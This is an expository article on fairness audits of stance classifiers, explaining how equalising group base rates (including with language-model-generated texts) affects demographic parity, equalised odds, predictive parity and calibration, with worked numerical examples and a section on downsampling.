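# Using text generated by language models to equalise group base rates in fairness audits of classifiers

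## Stance classifiers, group base rates and fairness audits

A fairness audit of a text classifier checks whether the classifier treats texts from different social groups alike. The auditor runs the classifier on texts from each group and compares the results. The comparison is harder to interpret when the groups hold different opinions. If 60 per cent of one group's texts support a policy and only 30 per cent of the other's do, a perfectly accurate classifier will label the first group's texts "favour" twice as often, and some standard fairness measures will show a gap. One remedy is to generate extra texts with a language model until both groups have the same base rate, meaning the same share of favourable examples. Few studies test exactly this procedure, and much of the evidence comes from related problems, chiefly the detection of toxic comments, with some from tabular data and machine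 translation.

### Stance detection and its uses

Stance detection means classifying a text as for, against or neutral towards a named target, such as a politician or a policy. *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection*, a survey by Pangtey, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), gives an example tweet for each label. A tweet that calls climate change the world's biggest terror threat is in favour of the target "Climate Change is the real concern". A tweet that begins "Life is sacred on all levels" is against "Legalization of Abortion". A tweet about what gender research contributes to nursing research is neutral towards "Feminist Movement", because its author mentions a related subject but takes no side.

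Stance is easy to confuse with mood. *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cheerful text which argues that the climate has always changed and that people should stop worrying and get on with real progress. Its tone is positive, but its stance towards "Climate Change is a Real Concern" is against. The two language models tested, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-70b, tended to classify cheerful texts as supportive and angry ones as opposed, and their errors also varied by target. Neither tendency directly concerns the writer's social group, but if one group writes about politics more angrily than another, confusing mood with stance could produce errors that differ by group.

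Researchers use stance classifiers to follow opinion on candidates during elections and on vaccines or mask mandates during epidemics. Pangtey and colleagues also list content moderation and rumour detection, where many replies denying a claim are a warning sign. *Retweeting patterns reveal partisan asymmetries in information sharing* (2026), a study of the 2020 US presidential election, used a DeepSeek language model to label 100,000 quote tweets as supporting, opposing or neutral towards the tweet they quoted. It relied on those labels to justify counting quote tweets together with plain retweets.

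Mistakes at this step affect the findings. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, gave three open models of about 7 billion parameters a set of 280 tweets on abortion, of which 67.5 per cent were against. Zephyr labelled only 27.9 per cent "against", and Mistral and Qwen each labelled 43.9 per cent that way. All three models had classed opposed tweets as neutral, which made a mostly opposed set of tweets look divided or undecided. These models are small and now old, so current systems may not make errors of this size.

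A further problem with comparing groups is that the classifier's errors may differ between them. *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026) used a language model to sort 17.7 million tweets into antagonising, critical and neither. To account for such differences, it estimated the classifier's error separately for each political camp, using annotated tweets from that camp.

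According to Axios' *State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students* (2025), the US government's "Catch and Revoke" effort uses AI to help officials review the social media posts of tens of thousands of foreign students, who could lose their visas over a post that looks "pro-Hamas". Whether a post supports Hamas is a question of stance, whatever software is used to answer it. Amnesty International's *Tech Made by Palantir and Babel Street Pose Surveillance Threats* (2025) describes one commercial tool, Babel X, that assigns a sentiment and a likely intent to people's posts, and warns that such inferences can wrongly mark pro-Palestinian content as antisemitic. The extent of the tool's role in visa decisions is only alleged. Its maker did not answer Amnesty's questions, and Palantir, whose software Amnesty also criticises, denied that its product powered the programme. Femia's *Our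 Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration's Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward* (2026), written for the group that represents three labour unions in a suit against the surveillance, reports that a federal court refused in October 2026 to dismiss the case. A student whose post is wrongly labelled "favour" could lose the right to stay in the country, so it matters a good deal whether this error is more common for people who write in one dialect than in another.

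### How a text gets its group

To compare groups, an auditor needs a group label for every text, but stance datasets rarely include one. Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025), in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, found no stance dataset with such labels on individual posts, so they added their own. Labels can be added in several ways, each of which gives a proxy for the social group.

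The most direct way to identify an author's group is to use what the author reports in a profile or a survey. This covers only people who choose to disclose their group, and they may write differently from people who don't. A dialect classifier needs only the text. Dubreuil and colleagues used one that returns a probability for each of four varieties of English, gave every tweet its most probable variety, and kept the tweets in African American English and Standard American English. They repeat the warning from the classifier's developers that not all African Americans speak African American English and not all its speakers are African American. Such an audit strictly measures how the stance classifier responds to a dialect, or to text that the dialect classifier labels as that dialect.

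Readability scores are a looser proxy. The Flesch score that Dubreuil and colleagues used is 206.835 minus 1.015 times the average number of words per sentence, minus 84.6 times the average number of syllables per word. A score of 80 or more counts as easy, and one below 30 as very difficult. They chose it partly because earlier research had found a correlation between readability and socio-economic status on social media. But a correlation across many users is weak evidence about who wrote any one tweet, since well-educated people often write short, plain tweets.

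The last common method is to look for names or identity terms in the text, such as "gay" or "Muslim". This usually identifies the group a text is about, which may not be the group its writer belongs to. Audits by writer and audits by group mentioned look similar but answer different questions. *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media* (2025) audits by writer, testing whether software that attributes anonymous texts to authors makes more mistakes for authors with certain demographic characteristics. Audits by group mentioned don't require knowing who wrote the text. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019) report that toxicity classifiers rated "Some people are gay" as toxic and the same sentence with "straight" as non-toxic. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) compares celebrities' names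 in the same way, and reports toxicity scores of 0.90 for "I hate Justin Timberlake" and 0.69 for "I hate Rihanna".

In practice, texts about a group and texts from a group can overlap. Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2020), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, point out that when a classifier treats the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity, the people whose harmless comments it wrongly censors are often gay people mentioning themselves. The distinction still matters a great deal for synthetic text. A language model can write about a group by naming it, but to supply texts *from* a group it has to imitate how members of that group write, and it is much harder to check whether it has succeeded.

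### The fairness criteria

Auditors often have no access to a classifier's internals. In a black-box audit, as *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) calls it, the auditor submits texts, records the classifier's labels and computes a fairness measure from them. The usual measures need only three symbols: s is a text's group, A or B; y is its true stance, 1 for "favour" and 0 for "against", leaving neutral texts aside; and ŷ is the classifier's label. P(… | …) is the share of texts with the first property among those with the second.

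- The base rate of group g is the share of its texts that are truly favourable: P(y = 1 | s = g).
- The true positive rate (TPR) of group g is the share of its truly favourable texts that the classifier labels "favour": P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = g).
- The false positive rate (FPR) of group g is the share of its truly unfavourable texts that the classifier labels "favour": P(ŷ = 1 | y = 0, s = g).
- Demographic parity holds when the classifier labels the same share of each group's texts "favour", right or wrong: P(ŷ = 1 | s = A) = P(ŷ = 1 | s = B).
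- Equal opportunity holds when the groups have the same TPR: P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = A) = P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = B).
- Equalised odds holds when the groups have the same TPR and also the same FPR, that is, when P(ŷ = 1 | y, s = A) = P(ŷ = 1 | y, s = B) both for y = 1 and for y = 0.
- Predictive parity holds when a "favour" label is correct equally often in each group: P(y = 1 | ŷ = 1, s = A) = P(y = 1 | ŷ = 1, s = B).

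Exact equality almost never occurs, so auditors report the difference between the two sides and call the classifier fair if the difference is below a threshold set by whoever commissions the audit. A practical advantage of demographic parity, which Biswas and colleagues mention, is that the auditor can compute it from the classifier's output alone, without knowing any text's true stance. The other three criteria require true labels.

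Dubreuil and colleagues compute equal opportunity twice, once with "favour" as the positive label and once with "against". The second calculation compares, across groups, the share of truly unfavourable texts that the model labels "against". If the model can give only those two answers, this share is 1 minus the false positive rate for "favour", so the two calculations together check equalised odds. The equivalence fails if a model answers "neutral" when the prompt offers only the two sides, as some of theirs did.

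### A worked example with two problems in it

Suppose an auditor has 1,100 texts about one politician, from two groups.

| | "Favour" | "Against" | Total | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 0.6 |
| Group B | 30 | 70 | 100 | 0.3 |

The table has four cells, one for each combination of group and true stance, with 600, 400, 30 and 70 texts. A group's TPR depends only on its "favour" cell and its FPR only on its "against" cell.

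Because the base rates differ, a perfect classifier would label 60 per cent of group A's texts "favour" but only 30 per cent of group B's, missing demographic parity by 30 percentage points. More data with the same base rates would leave the gap at 30 points, even with 3,000 favourable and 7,000 unfavourable texts from group B.

Group B is also small, which is a separate problem. Its TPR is measured on 30 texts, so one extra misread text moves it by more than three points. If the classifier would in the long run recognise 80 per cent of favourable texts from either group, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 14 points for group B and about 3 for group A. An auditor could easily measure a gap of ten points in equal opportunity where none exists, or miss a real one. Had group B contributed 60 favourable and 40 unfavourable texts, its base rate would equal group A's, but its TPR would still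 be imprecise.

Real datasets show both problems. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) released a set of 1.8 million online comments in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. Of all the comments, 8 per cent were toxic, compared with 13.7 per cent of those that mentioned women and 28.4 per cent of those that mentioned homosexual people. Group sizes also differed, with 53,429 comments that mentioned women and 1,291 that mentioned heterosexual people. The difference in size can be even larger between dialects. Dubreuil and colleagues had 20,575 political tweets in Standard American English and 339 in African American English.

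Generated text could help with both problems. If a language model wrote 75 favourable texts in the manner of group B, the group would have 105 favourable and 70 unfavourable texts, a base rate of 0.6, and its TPR would be estimated from 105 texts instead of 30. But 75 of the 105 would be synthetic, so the smaller margin of error would be useful only if the classifier handled them as it would handle real ones. Biswas and colleagues ask that an audit have many texts for each group and that the texts represent the population the classifier serves. Adding generated texts increases their number but makes them somewhat less representative.

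### Balanced test sets in toxicity research

The idea of building a test set with equal base rates came from work on toxic comments. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) at Google's subsidiary Jigsaw traced a classifier's bias against identity terms to an imbalance in its training data, where words such as "gay" appeared disproportionately in toxic comments. A test set of ordinary comments would have had the same imbalance, so they wrote sentence templates with a blank and filled it with one identity term after another. Among the templates reprinted in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (2019), "I am ___" and "Being ___ is wonderful" are non-toxic, while "I hate ___" and "You are a moronic ___" are toxic. Every term appears in the same sentences, so all terms have the same base rate, and a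 difference in scores between two terms can come only from the terms themselves.

Borkan and colleagues used a version with 77,000 such sentences, half of them toxic, covering 50 identity terms. They used it to test two releases of Perspective, Jigsaw's public toxicity classifier. Jigsaw had trained the later release on additional non-toxic text containing identity terms. One of their measures is the probability that a non-toxic sentence with a given term scores lower than a toxic sentence without it. For "homosexual", this was 0.43 in the earlier release, below the 0.5 expected by chance, and 0.91 in the later one.

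The improvement was less consistent on real comments. Borkan and colleagues had people label real comments for toxicity and for the identities mentioned, and tested both releases on those too. The later release did better for most identities on comments of fewer than 100 characters, but much less changed across comments of all lengths. The terms with the worst scores in the synthetic set, which was built from templates, matched the groups with the worst scores in the real one, but the real comments showed more bias overall and more variation between groups. Testing on the templates alone would have made the repair look more complete than it was. Borkan and colleagues warn that synthetic test sets "may not provide accurate results for real scenarios with different data distributions".

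Part of the problem is the templates' wording. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022) altered templates slightly while keeping their meaning and found that the measured bias changed greatly on four language tasks, sometimes in direction as well as size. Its suggested improvements include more varied and natural test sentences, which a language model could write and people could check. ToxiGen, a large collection of machine-written toxic and harmless statements about minority groups, appeared the same year.

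## Which fairness criteria change when base rates are equalised

Sentence templates give every group the same base rate by design. Adding generated texts to a dataset with unequal base rates is meant to equalise them too. Simple algebra shows which fairness criteria this changes and by how much.

### Two formulas

Write p for a group's base rate. The classifier's "favour" labels in that group come from two sources. A share p of the texts is truly favourable, and the classifier labels a fraction TPR of these "favour". The other 1 − p are unfavourable, and it labels a fraction FPR of these "favour" by mistake. Adding the two gives the share of the group's texts that the classifier labels "favour":

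share = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

Only the first term counts correct labels. Precision, the quantity that predictive parity compares across groups, is that term divided by the whole:

precision = TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

Equalising base rates should affect demographic parity and predictive parity, because the formulas for selection rate and precision both include the base rate. It should not affect equal opportunity or equalised odds, which depend on TPR and FPR. Each of those rates is calculated from examples in one group with one true label, so it stays the same when only the number of those examples changes.

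A classifier with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 in both groups, which we call the equal-error classifier, satisfies equalised odds exactly. In group A of the running example, which has 1,100 texts across both groups, it labels 480 of the 600 favourable texts and 80 of the 400 unfavourable ones "favour", or 560 out of 1,000. In group B, it labels 24 of the 30 favourable texts and 14 of the 70 unfavourable ones "favour", or 38 out of 100.

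| Base rates in A and B | Share labelled "favour" in A and B | Precision in A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.3 | 0.56 and 0.38 | 0.86 and 0.63 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.56 and 0.56 | 0.86 and 0.86 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.80 and 0.80 |

At the original base rates, the groups differ by 18 percentage points in the share predicted positive and by about 23 in precision. Equalising the base rates removes both gaps, even though the classifier and its error rates are unchanged.

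When two groups have the same TPR and FPR, the parity gap is (TPR − FPR) times the difference in base rates, here 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. A more accurate classifier therefore has a wider gap. The gap would be 0.3 for a perfect classifier and zero for a coin toss.

### When TPR and FPR stay the same

Balancing leaves TPR and FPR unchanged if the classifier stays fixed and the texts within each cell keep the same distribution. Asiaee and Aryan (2026) prove this in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* for any classifier that compares a score with a threshold. In their setting, the base rate may change differently in each group, but the distribution of texts within a cell, such as favourable texts from group B, stays the same. Any function of the text, including the classifier's label, therefore also keeps the same distribution within that cell.

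Their experiments support this. On synthetic data, the equalised-odds gap stayed near 0.03 however far they moved the base rates, while the parity gap rose from almost nothing to more than 0.2. When they resampled the Adult dataset, a standard set of US census records for predicting income, the unadjusted classifier had a parity gap of 0.216 with base rates of 0.08 and 0.45, and still 0.149 with base rates of 0.20 and 0.25. A five-point difference in base rates can produce at most a five-point parity gap, so most of the remaining gap must come from error rates that differ between the groups. Separating these two causes is the main reason to equalise base rates in an audit.

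Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, illustrate the point by discarding a random half of the positive examples. Doing the same to group A's favourable cell leaves 300 texts, of which the equal-error classifier labels about 240 correctly. Its TPR is still 0.8, but its precision falls from 0.86 to 0.75 because all 80 false positives remain.

The word "random" is essential here. Suppose group B's 30 favourable tweets consist of 20 plain ones, which the classifier gets right 90 per cent of the time, and 10 ironic ones, which it gets right 60 per cent of the time, giving the TPR of 0.8. If the auditor now adds 75 plain tweets, the TPR rises to 0.87, and the classifier appears to recognise support better in group B than in group A. Adding tweets from another month or about another politician could also change the TPR, as can adding generated texts that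 are easier or harder to classify than real ones.

Even when both conditions hold, they guarantee only that the expected TPR stays the same, and the measured TPR becomes noisier as the number of positive cases in a group falls. In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) drew samples of 1,100 people from the Adult data, with positive shares between 1 and 99 per cent, and tested six types of classifier on a third of each sample. At 1 per cent, the test set has about two positive cases per group, so a group's measured TPR can take few values other than 0, 0.5 or 1. Measured TPR gaps were unstable when positives were few, and precision gaps were even more unstable. However, Brzezinski and colleagues trained new classifiers at every ratio, so some of the instability may come from the classifiers themselves.

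### Equal shares from unequal errors

Demographic parity on a balanced set can also hold when it should worry the auditor. Suppose a second classifier, the unequal-error classifier, has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 in group A, but a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.5 in group B. With a base rate of 0.5 in each group, the shares labelled "favour" are

group A: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.6

group B: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6

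Demographic parity holds exactly, yet the classifier misses 30 per cent of group B's favourable texts and only 10 per cent of group A's.

At any common base rate p, the parity gap is p times the TPR gap plus (1 − p) times the FPR gap, where each gap is A minus B. At p = 0.5, this is half the sum of the TPR and FPR gaps. Here the TPR gap is +0.2 and the FPR gap is −0.2, so the parity gap is zero.

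If the two gaps have the same sign, the classifier predicts "favour" more often for one group whatever its members write, and the parity gap on a balanced set is the average of the two. If the signs are opposite, the classifier is more accurate for one group. The unequal-error classifier correctly classifies 80 per cent of group A's texts in the balanced set and 60 per cent of group B's. This sort of failure is to be expected with a dialect that was rare in the training data, and an auditor who checks only demographic parity on a balanced set could miss it entirely.

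Dubreuil and colleagues balanced their samples in this way and found that Mistral-7B was up to 40 percentage points less likely to recognise opposition to marijuana in simply worded posts than in other posts. If a model can answer only "favour" or "against", a 40-point shortfall is also a 40-point FPR gap for "favour", and it adds 20 points to the parity gap on a balanced sample.

The parity gap also depends on which common base rate the auditor chooses. For the unequal-error classifier, the two groups' shares of positive predictions are 0.66 and 0.62 if both base rates are 0.6, and 0.48 and 0.56 if both are 0.3. The gap is +4 points at a base rate of 0.6, 0 at 0.5 and −8 at 0.3, so a parity gap measured on balanced data means little without each group's TPR and FPR.

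Precision reveals the problem in this example, at 0.75 for group A and 0.58 for group B on the evenly split set. This difference follows from a general rule. When two groups have the same base rate and match on any two of the four quantities (share, precision, TPR and FPR), they must also match on the other two, except with degenerate classifiers whose "favour" labels are never right or never wrong. An auditor who finds both demographic parity and predictive parity on a balanced set has therefore also established equalised odds.

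### What unequal base rates rule out

With unequal base rates, a useful classifier cannot meet certain combinations of criteria at all.

Demographic parity and equalised odds generally conflict when base rates differ. If the groups share a TPR and an FPR, the parity gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR, which would mean that the predicted label carries no information about stance. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) illustrates the conflict with an invented bank that preselects mortgage applicants. A third of the experienced workers and a tenth of the young workers would repay on time. A classifier that picks 30 per cent of each group regardless of merit meets both criteria. Another picks 35 per cent of each group and has the same FPR in both, but fails equalised odds because it recognises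 80 per cent of the young workers who would repay and only 45 per cent of the experienced ones. Equal opportunity on its own is compatible with demographic parity, but then the FPRs must differ.

Asiaee and Aryan set a separate threshold for each group to force parity on a working classifier. This cut the parity gap from 0.106 to 0.020 but raised the equalised-odds gap from 0.029 to about 0.15.

The clash between equalised odds and predictive parity became famous through COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was correct about equally often for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that these findings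 go together, by rearranging the precision formula:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × TPR

In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. Suppose, for illustration, that precision is 0.65 and TPR is 0.7 for both groups. The equation then gives false positive rates of 39 and 24 per cent, and no adjustment can equalise them without changing precision or TPR. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) mentions one practical exception, a classifier that makes no false positives. Such a classifier need not predict perfectly, because it can miss many favourable texts as long as it misses the same proportion in each group.

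Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020) show in *Fairness Metrics* that when base rates differ, a classifier can satisfy both demographic parity and predictive parity only if the groups' TPRs are in the inverse ratio of their base rates. If the base rate is 0.6 in group A and 0.3 in group B, the TPR in group A must be half the TPR in group B, so the classifier can recognise at most half of group A's favourable texts. Garg et al. also show that no classifier, not even a perfect one, can satisfy demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity together when base rates differ.

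Equal base rates remove all these conflicts, but they do not guarantee that a classifier satisfies any of the criteria. For example, the unequal-error classifier fails equal opportunity, equalised odds and predictive parity on an evenly split set.

Balancing can also create a gap in precision between groups. Suppose a classifier has a TPR of 0.8 in both groups, with an FPR of 0.30 in group A and 0.086 in group B. At the original base rates of 0.6 and 0.3, its precision is 0.80 in each group, so predictive parity holds on the texts it is used on. On a set balanced to a base rate of 0.5 in each group, its precision becomes 0.73 in group A and 0.90 in group B. The FPRs were already unequal before balancing, but someone who cares only whether a "favour" label is equally reliable in both groups would get the wrong answer from the balanced set.

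### Calibrated scores and counterfactual fairness

Many classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1 before they produce a label. The score is calibrated within a group if it matches the actual proportion of favourable texts, so that, for example, 70 per cent of the group's texts with a score of 0.7 are truly favourable. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider calibration together with two further conditions. The average score of favourable texts should be the same in each group, and so should the average score of unfavourable texts. These two conditions extend equalised odds from labels to scores.

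Their argument follows the same pattern as the share formula. If favourable texts score y on average and unfavourable ones x, a group with base rate p has an average score of y × p + x × (1 − p). Calibration requires this average to equal p. Many pairs of x and y satisfy the equation for one base rate, but only x = 0 and y = 1 satisfy it for two different base rates. The three conditions can therefore all hold only if the base rates are equal or the scores are perfect.

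Equalising the base rates usually spoils existing calibration. For example, if groups A and B have base rates of 0.6 and 0.3, and half of the texts with a score of 0.5 are favourable in each group, then after balancing to 0.5, only 40 per cent of such texts are favourable in group A and 70 per cent in group B. This happens because balancing changes the proportion of favourable texts without changing the scores. Asiaee and Aryan correct for this by multiplying the odds that a score implies by the group's new odds of "favour" and dividing by its old odds. Auditors should apply this correction before judging calibration on a balanced set. Calibration also does not guarantee predictive parity. In an example by Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, a calibrated score with a threshold of 0.49 accepts 60 loan applicants from each of two groups, but 40 repay in one group and 35 in the other.

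Counterfactual fairness requires the classifier's label to stay the same when only the group marker in a text changes, for instance from "gay" to "straight". Each test compares a text with an altered copy of itself, so the individual results do not depend on the base rate, but their average does. If the label flips for 10 per cent of favourable texts and 2 per cent of unfavourable ones, the overall flip rate is 6.8 per cent at a base rate of 0.6 and 4.4 per cent at 0.3. Auditors can avoid this dependence by reporting separate flip rates for favourable and unfavourable texts.

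### Three labels

Stance datasets usually also have a neutral label, so the share formula needs a third term. Suppose that, in both groups, the classifier assigns the label "favour" to 80 per cent of favourable texts, 10 per cent of unfavourable texts and 30 per cent of neutral texts. Half of each group's texts are favourable, so the base rates are equal in the usual sense. Of all group A's texts, 40 per cent are unfavourable and 10 per cent are neutral, while in group B 10 per cent are unfavourable and 40 per cent are neutral.

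group A: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.47

group B: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.53

A parity gap of six points remains, and precision is 0.85 in group A and 0.75 in group B. To remove both gaps, the auditor has to equalise the shares of all three stances between the groups, which means controlling six cells instead of four.

Merging "against" and "neutral" into "not favour" can make equalised odds appear to fail even when the classifier treats each stance identically in both groups. In this example, the FPR for the merged class is 0.14 in group A and 0.26 in group B because it depends on each group's mix of "against" and "neutral" texts.

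The third label also weakens one of the incompatibility results. del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2020), in *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning*, state in general terms that demographic parity and equalised odds cannot both hold if stance is related to group and the classifier's label is related to stance. This is right for two labels, but there are exceptions with three. If a classifier cannot tell neutral texts from unfavourable ones, and the groups differ only in their mix of these two, it can satisfy both criteria and still recognise support well.

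Even in a two-label audit, the way the auditor handles neutral answers can change both the TPR and the base rate. On one of the sets of political tweets that Dubreuil and colleagues used, Mistral gave neither of the two permitted answers in 66 per cent of cases and Llama in 64 per cent, while GPT-3.5 almost always gave one of them. Suppose a model gives 100 favourable texts 32 "favour" answers, 8 "against" and 60 "neutral". Its TPR is 0.32 if the auditor counts neutral answers as misses and 0.80 if the auditor drops them. Dropping them can also unbalance the groups' base rates. If the same model answers "neutral" to 20 of 100 unfavourable texts, 40 favourable and 80 unfavourable texts remain, and the base rate falls from a half to a third.

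### From the balanced set back to real base rates

Balanced figures describe groups with equal numbers of positives and negatives, but few real groups are like this. To learn how the classifier behaves in use, the auditor puts the TPR and FPR from the balanced set, along with the real base rates, into the formulas for the share predicted positive and precision. For the equal-error classifier, this gives the original shares of 0.56 and 0.38 and precisions of 0.86 and 0.63.

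*Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) gives a version that works directly on counts. Suppose the balanced set contains 100 favourable and 100 unfavourable texts from group B, and the classifier labels 80 of the favourable texts and 20 of the unfavourable ones "favour". The base rate is 0.5 in this set but 0.3 in the real data, so the auditor multiplies the 80 correct labels by 0.3/0.5 and the 20 false ones by 0.7/0.5. This gives 48 correct labels and 28 false ones, a precision of 0.63.

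The correction is largest when the stance is rare. On an evenly split test set, the equal-error classifier's precision is 0.80. If only one in a hundred posts that an agency screens supports a banned organisation, precision falls to 0.04, meaning that about 96 of every 100 posts labelled "favour" would be mislabelled.

At such low base rates, small errors in the FPR cause large errors in precision. With a TPR of 0.8 and a base rate of 5 per cent, raising the FPR from 0.02 to 0.04 lowers precision from 0.68 to 0.51. An auditor who measured the FPR on a few dozen texts could not tell these two cases apart, so a converted figure needs a margin of error computed after the conversion.

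Conversion also works in the other direction. Siblini and colleagues tested it on credit card transactions of which 0.17 per cent were fraudulent. They discarded transactions at random until the set had a chosen base rate, computed the measure, and averaged it over 1,000 repetitions. Putting the same base rate into a formula gave results close to these averages. So an auditor who has reliable TPRs and FPRs can calculate the balanced results by entering a base rate of 0.5, without building a balanced set. Extra texts are useful only if they improve the estimates of TPR and FPR, as they might in group B, which has only 30 favourable texts.

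The base rate can also change which of two models scores higher. Researchers often rank classifiers by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and TPR. On an evenly split test set, a model with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 has an F1 of 0.82, while a model with a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.71. At a base rate of 0.1 the ranking reverses, with F1 scores of 0.39 and 0.48. Siblini and colleagues compared 30 models on each of four very unbalanced datasets and found that recomputing the measures at a base rate of 0.5 often changed how the models ranked. They advise choosing a reference base rate close to the real one. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on controlling language models, also recomputes F1 at a fixed base rate, so that the score does not depend on the proportion of positive examples in the test set.

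All this requires the real base rates, and an auditor may have no stance labels for the texts that the classifier meets in use. The share formula can supply an estimate if one solves it for p:

p = (share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If the equal-error classifier labels 38 per cent of group B's new texts "favour", the estimate is (0.38 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.3. The method fails when TPR and FPR are close, because dividing by their small difference magnifies any error. Asiaee and Aryan tried two more elaborate estimators and found them nearly equivalent with at least 500 unlabelled cases per group.

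They also prove that a classifier that meets demographic parity at one set of base rates will almost always violate it at another, unless its labels are uninformative or the changes in the two groups offset each other. Meeting demographic parity on a balanced set therefore does not guarantee meeting it in use.

### Is a gap caused by base rates unfair?

A balanced audit of the equal-error classifier shows that the 18-point parity gap came entirely from the groups' opinions. It does not show whether the gap is unfair, and official rules do little to settle that. Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* that the EU's AI Act defines neither bias nor fairness, and that neither standards bodies nor researchers have a universal definition of fairness.

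One argument against calling the parity gap unfair is that a classifier's output should reflect what people wrote. *Ensuring Fairness under Prior Probability Shifts* (2020) proposes comparing each group's predicted share with its own true share, instead of with the other group's predicted share. A perfect classifier passes this test, but the equal-error classifier fails it. It understates support in group A by 4 points and overstates it in group B by 8, so the parity gap is 18 points when the real difference in opinion is 30. That gap is too small for a researcher who uses the classifier to measure public opinion. Both errors disappear on an evenly split set, so a balanced audit misses them.

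The case for parity depends on why the groups' base rates differ. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) argues that decisions should satisfy parity if the groups have equal potential and the recorded difference between them comes from mismeasurement or from circumstances people did not choose. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) accepts that parity may be closer to fair where past mistreatment explains the difference, but warns that enforcing parity blindly can be unfair to individuals, and recommends finding out why the base rates differ.

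These arguments are about abilities and opportunities, and they only partly apply to opinions. Chouldechova considers parity well suited to hiring and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. It is usually even harder to justify for stance detection. Tenants and landlords disagree about rent control because their interests differ, even if neither group has been wronged. A "favour" label is also not in itself a benefit that groups should share equally.

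Differences in base rates matter when the label has consequences. The equal-error classifier wrongly labels 8 per cent of all group A's texts "favour" and 14 per cent of group B's, because group B has more unfavourable texts to misread. If a "favour" label can lead to someone losing a visa, members of group B are more likely to lose theirs by mistake, even though the FPR is the same. Fadina and Schmidt (2024), in *When fairness metrics fail*, make the general point that equal error rates do not ensure equal consequences. They prove that equalised odds and equal base rates together leave neither group worse off on average, provided that false positives and false negatives are equally bad for the person, and add that base rates will often differ in practice. An audit on a balanced set makes the base rates equal artificially, which hides this difference in risk.

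The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends parity for assessing risk profiling and does not explicitly mention error rates, according to Bargh and colleagues. They warn that parity can hide unequal error rates and can be absent even when error rates are equal, so they want assessors to examine base rates first.

The best reason to take a parity gap seriously even if it disappears after balancing is that the recorded stances may contain errors. Suppose 40 of group B's 100 texts are truly favourable, but annotators who do not know the dialect mark ten of them "against", so the recorded base rate is 0.3. A classifier that reproduces the recorded labels, including these mistakes, has a perfect TPR and FPR when scored against them, both before and after balancing. Ten percentage points of the original parity gap come from misreading group B, and equalising the recorded base rates would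 remove the only sign of that error.

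## Equalising base rates with real texts only

Auditors can equalise base rates by downsampling or reweighting the texts they already have. Downsampling discards texts from cells that have too many, while reweighting keeps every text but counts some more heavily than others. Both methods use only real texts, so they avoid the errors that a generator might introduce, but neither adds texts to the smallest cell.

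### Downsampling and reweighting

In the running example, group A has 600 favourable and 400 unfavourable texts, and group B has 30 and 70. To downsample to an even split, the auditor keeps group B's 30 favourable texts, the smallest cell, and draws 30 texts at random from each of the other three. Each group then has a base rate of 0.5, but the auditor has thrown away 980 of the 1,100 texts.

Downsampling makes the comparison less precise. The standard error of a measured TPR is its typical distance from the rate the classifier would show on an endless supply of similar texts. For n texts it is √(TPR × (1 − TPR) / n). At a TPR of 0.7, this gives 0.084 for 30 texts and 0.019 for 600. The standard error of the gap between two groups is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. It is 0.086 when one group has 30 texts and the other has 600, and 0.118 after downsampling leaves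 30 in each. An auditor can usually tell a gap from zero only if it is about twice its standard error, so the smallest detectable gap rises from about 17 percentage points to 23.

The auditor can avoid most of this loss, because the groups need equal base rates but not equal sizes. Cutting group A's favourable cell from 600 texts to 171 gives both groups a base rate of 0.3 and leaves group B unchanged. Cutting group B's unfavourable cell from 70 texts to 20 would also equalise the base rates, at 0.6, but would leave only 20 texts for estimating group B's FPR.

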